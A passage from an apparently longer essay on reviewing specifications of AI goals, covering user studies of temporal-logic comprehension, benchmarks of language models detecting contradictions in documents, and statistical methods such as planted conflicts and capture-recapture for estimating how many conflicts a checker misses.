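Training may help a lot. In one group of computer science students who answered the questions as homework after a lecture on LTL, 92% of the answers were correct. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutoring program built around the mistakes found in the surveys. But the homework questions concerned single formulas, and a reviewer has to understand what many formulas permit together.

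### Judging what a specification permits

The capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues comes closer to a reviewer's job. Its 62 participants judged whether specifications guaranteed a win, and they were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications did guarantee a win, so approving all of them unread would have been right about 50% of the time.

Siu and colleagues also tested whether an easier format helps, presenting each specification as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, which suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main problem. The 13 participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better on average, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their correct ones.

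The same researchers looked at 25 papers that call temporal logic interpretable or make a similar claim. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

In a 2024 follow-up, Siu and colleagues tried to improve people's accuracy by making them work through examples. The 55 participants were mostly members of the public, and each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. Some had to draw three winning plans before they could approve a specification, or one losing plan before they could reject it.

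| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing plans | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew plans without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew plans, with a program rejecting any that broke the specification | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing plans took much longer, with no significant difference in accuracy. Overall accuracy was 65%, higher than the earlier 45%, but the follow-up offered two answers instead of three, so guessing would have scored 50%. Participants were no longer significantly worse at judging flawed specifications. The follow-up therefore confirms that the task is difficult but not that people are biased towards approval.

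In the group without feedback, 34% of the plans broke the specification, so the participants had often misunderstood the rules. But participants who wrongly approved a flawed specification tended to have drawn plans that obeyed the rules and won. They understood the specification well enough to produce good examples, but missed the bad plans it also allowed. One participant took a better approach and imagined a robot that was trying to lose.

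A solver is well suited to this kind of search if somebody can state the goal exactly, as with winning the game. "Watch out for nearby cyclists" is much harder to formalize. Engineers distinguish between verification, which tests whether a system meets its requirements, and validation, which tests whether those requirements serve the people who will use it. A consistency check can give a clean report on unsafe requirements, and Nancy Leveson, who helped develop the checks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system, holds that virtually all software accidents come from such requirements, not from mistakes in implementing them.

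Software can still help with validation by finding unusual cases for a person to judge, as Siu and colleagues suggest. For the chatbot, a solver could find that the revised rules permit an 80-word answer about an overdose. The developer might never have thought of this case, but would know at once whether it is acceptable.

### Planting known conflicts

A tool that searches incompletely can miss conflicts. A reviewer can estimate how many by planting some conflicts and counting how many of them the tool reports. If the reviewer plants 20 and the tool finds 15 of them, along with nine real conflicts, its recall on the planted conflicts is 75%. If it is equally good at finding real ones, there are about 9 / 0.75 = 12 real conflicts in all, so about three are still unfound.

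Recall also shows how much a clean report is worth. If a tool finds each conflict with probability *r*, and misses are independent, the chance that it reports none of *k* conflicts is

$$(1-r)^k$$

| Conflicts in the specification | Chance of a clean report at 40% recall | At 60% recall | At 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 36% | 16% | 1% |
| 3 | 22% | 6% | 0.1% |

If a tool finds 60% of conflicts, a clean report is fairly good evidence that a specification doesn't contain three conflicts, but weak evidence that it doesn't contain one. The evidence against three is weaker if the tool tends to miss the same kind of conflict every time, because it will probably miss all three if they are of that kind.

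The planted conflicts have to be about as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. *ContraVis* (2026), a paper on legal contracts, describes a method in which GPT-4.1 writes a sentence that contradicts part of a contract. One small language model then scores how clearly the two contradict each other, and another tests whether the new sentence reads naturally. An expert reviews the sentences that pass both tests. The test for natural wording makes the planted sentences harder to spot, but the contradiction test discards any contradiction too subtle for a small model to recognize. Recall on the remaining contradictions is therefore probably higher than recall on real conflicts.

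### How many contradictions language models find

Experts can plant subtler faults than a model can. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2026) had experts insert an inconsistency into each of a set of long technical documents. Kensho, the company behind the study, explains in *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* that the experts varied the distance between the conflicting passages and used numbers, words and cross-references. GPT-5, which was the best model tested but is no longer current, found 64% of the inconsistencies. The documents were mainly financial, so this figure is only a rough guide to how well a model would do on a goal specification.

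Lovering was surprised that GPT-5 also found inconsistencies that were already in the documents. An unexpected report in such a test may therefore be correct, and somebody has to read it before counting it as an error.

In *Policy Central*, Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026) tested language models on 26 real conflicts between rules in the manuals of an American police department. For example, one rule requires a two-hour refresher course every year and another requires four hours. The manuals contain 19,737 short sections, which form about 195 million pairs. The table shows how many of the conflicts different methods found.

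| Method | Conflicts found |
|---|---|
| The models receive the two conflicting sections, or a short list that contains the conflicting rule | 88.5% |
| The models compare every rule in one document with every section of another | 61.5% |
| A search finds sections with similar meaning, and a model judges each pair | 42% to 46% |

The models were much better at judging a conflict than at finding one. The search for similar sections does worst because conflicting rules may share little wording. For example, one rule forbids narcotics officers from wearing a uniform off duty, and another requires officers to wear one on extra-duty jobs. Neither rule was among the 20 sections most similar to the other. VeriSpec groups rules by topic, so it could miss conflicts in the same way.

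With only 26 conflicts, the 61.5% could easily be off by 15 percentage points or more in either direction. It may also be too high, because Baker and colleagues used Claude Haiku to extract claims when they built the test set, and the tool they tested uses the same model to extract rules, a dependency they acknowledge. If Haiku overlooks a rule both times, any conflict involving it never enters the test set, so the tool's failure to find it doesn't count.

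Experiments with short sets of statements suggest that some models can recognize a contradiction almost every time if they don't have to search for it. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports a test in which models received contradictory statements about where places lie and could either infer how two places were related or point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o pointed it out in 15% of cases, and o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so in 99%.

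The ability to reason does not guarantee that a model will detect contradictions. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), five small open-weight models without special training in reasoning never detected a contradiction among the premises of a logic problem, and two larger ones almost never did. Models trained to reason did better, but none reached the paper's 95% threshold. The paper suggests that the models without such training completed the chain of reasoning as if nothing were wrong. A model that answers questions correctly from a specification may therefore be useless for checking it for conflicts.

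*Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) found that models recognized contradictions between two documents more easily than contradictions within one. Most models did about as well or slightly better when the conflicting documents were far apart in the input. A model spec is a single document, so its contradictions may be harder to detect.

### Comparing two checkers

A reviewer can also estimate the number of missed conflicts without planting any. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals, and software teams use it for faults that reviewers find in documents. Suppose one checker finds 12 real conflicts, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second checker found half of the first checker's conflicts. If it finds half of all conflicts, its 10 imply a total of 20:

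$$N \approx \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together, the checkers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 of an estimated 20 faults, so about four remain unfound. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the method requires the number of faults found by both inspectors as well as each inspector's total. The reviewer has to remove false reports first, because they distort all three numbers.

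A small overlap between the checkers' findings suggests many conflicts are still unfound, but the estimate is unstable when the counts are small. If the checkers shared four conflicts instead of six, the estimated total would rise from 20 to 30. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says a suitable estimate needs at least four inspectors.

The calculation assumes that a conflict found by one checker is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the second. Suppose the specification actually contains 40 conflicts, and neither checker can find the 20 in which the two rules share no vocabulary. The checkers could still find 12 and 10 conflicts, with six in common, all from the other 20. The estimate would still be 20 conflicts in total, with four unfound, but the true number unfound would be 24, and nobody could detect the error from the two lists alone.

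The estimate is too low even if the checkers only tend to miss the same conflicts. For example, each checker might find 80% of 20 easy conflicts and 20% of 20 hard ones.

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by each checker | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Found by both, on average | 12.8 | 0.8 | 13.6 |
| Found by neither, on average | 0.8 | 12.8 | 13.6 |

The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 13.6, or about 29. Since the checkers found about 26 between them, only three conflicts seem to be missing, but the real number is almost 14. In general, if the checkers find conflict *i* with probabilities *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ, and $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are the averages, the estimate is roughly

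$$N \cdot \frac{\bar p\,\bar q}{\bar p\,\bar q + \text{cov}(p,q)}$$

When conflicts that are hard for one checker to find also tend to be hard for the other, the covariance cov(*p*, *q*) is positive and the estimate is too low. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for some faults being harder to find than others. These versions can reduce the error, but they cannot count conflicts that no checker could ever find.

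Using checkers that work differently, such as a solver and a language-model critic, therefore helps. If they tend to find different conflicts, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high, which is usually the safer error. Using different prompts with one model may help a little. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) found that no single combination of model and prompt caught every true contradiction in a set of privacy policies, and that varying the prompts improved coverage.

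Repeated runs of one checker allow a similar estimate. VeriSpec's five runs on the Model Spec produced 13 different reports, at least nine of which came up only once. A common estimator, due to the statistician Anne Chao, squares the number of findings that came up once and divides by twice the number that came up twice. Its lowest value here comes from assuming that nine reports came up once and the other four twice:

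$$\frac{9^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 10$$

This suggests that further runs would produce at least ten new reports. If reviewers accepted them at the same rate as before, about four would be real conflicts. All five runs used the same model and the same groups of rules, so the estimate leaves out conflicts that this model can't recognize and conflicts between rules that were never in the same group.
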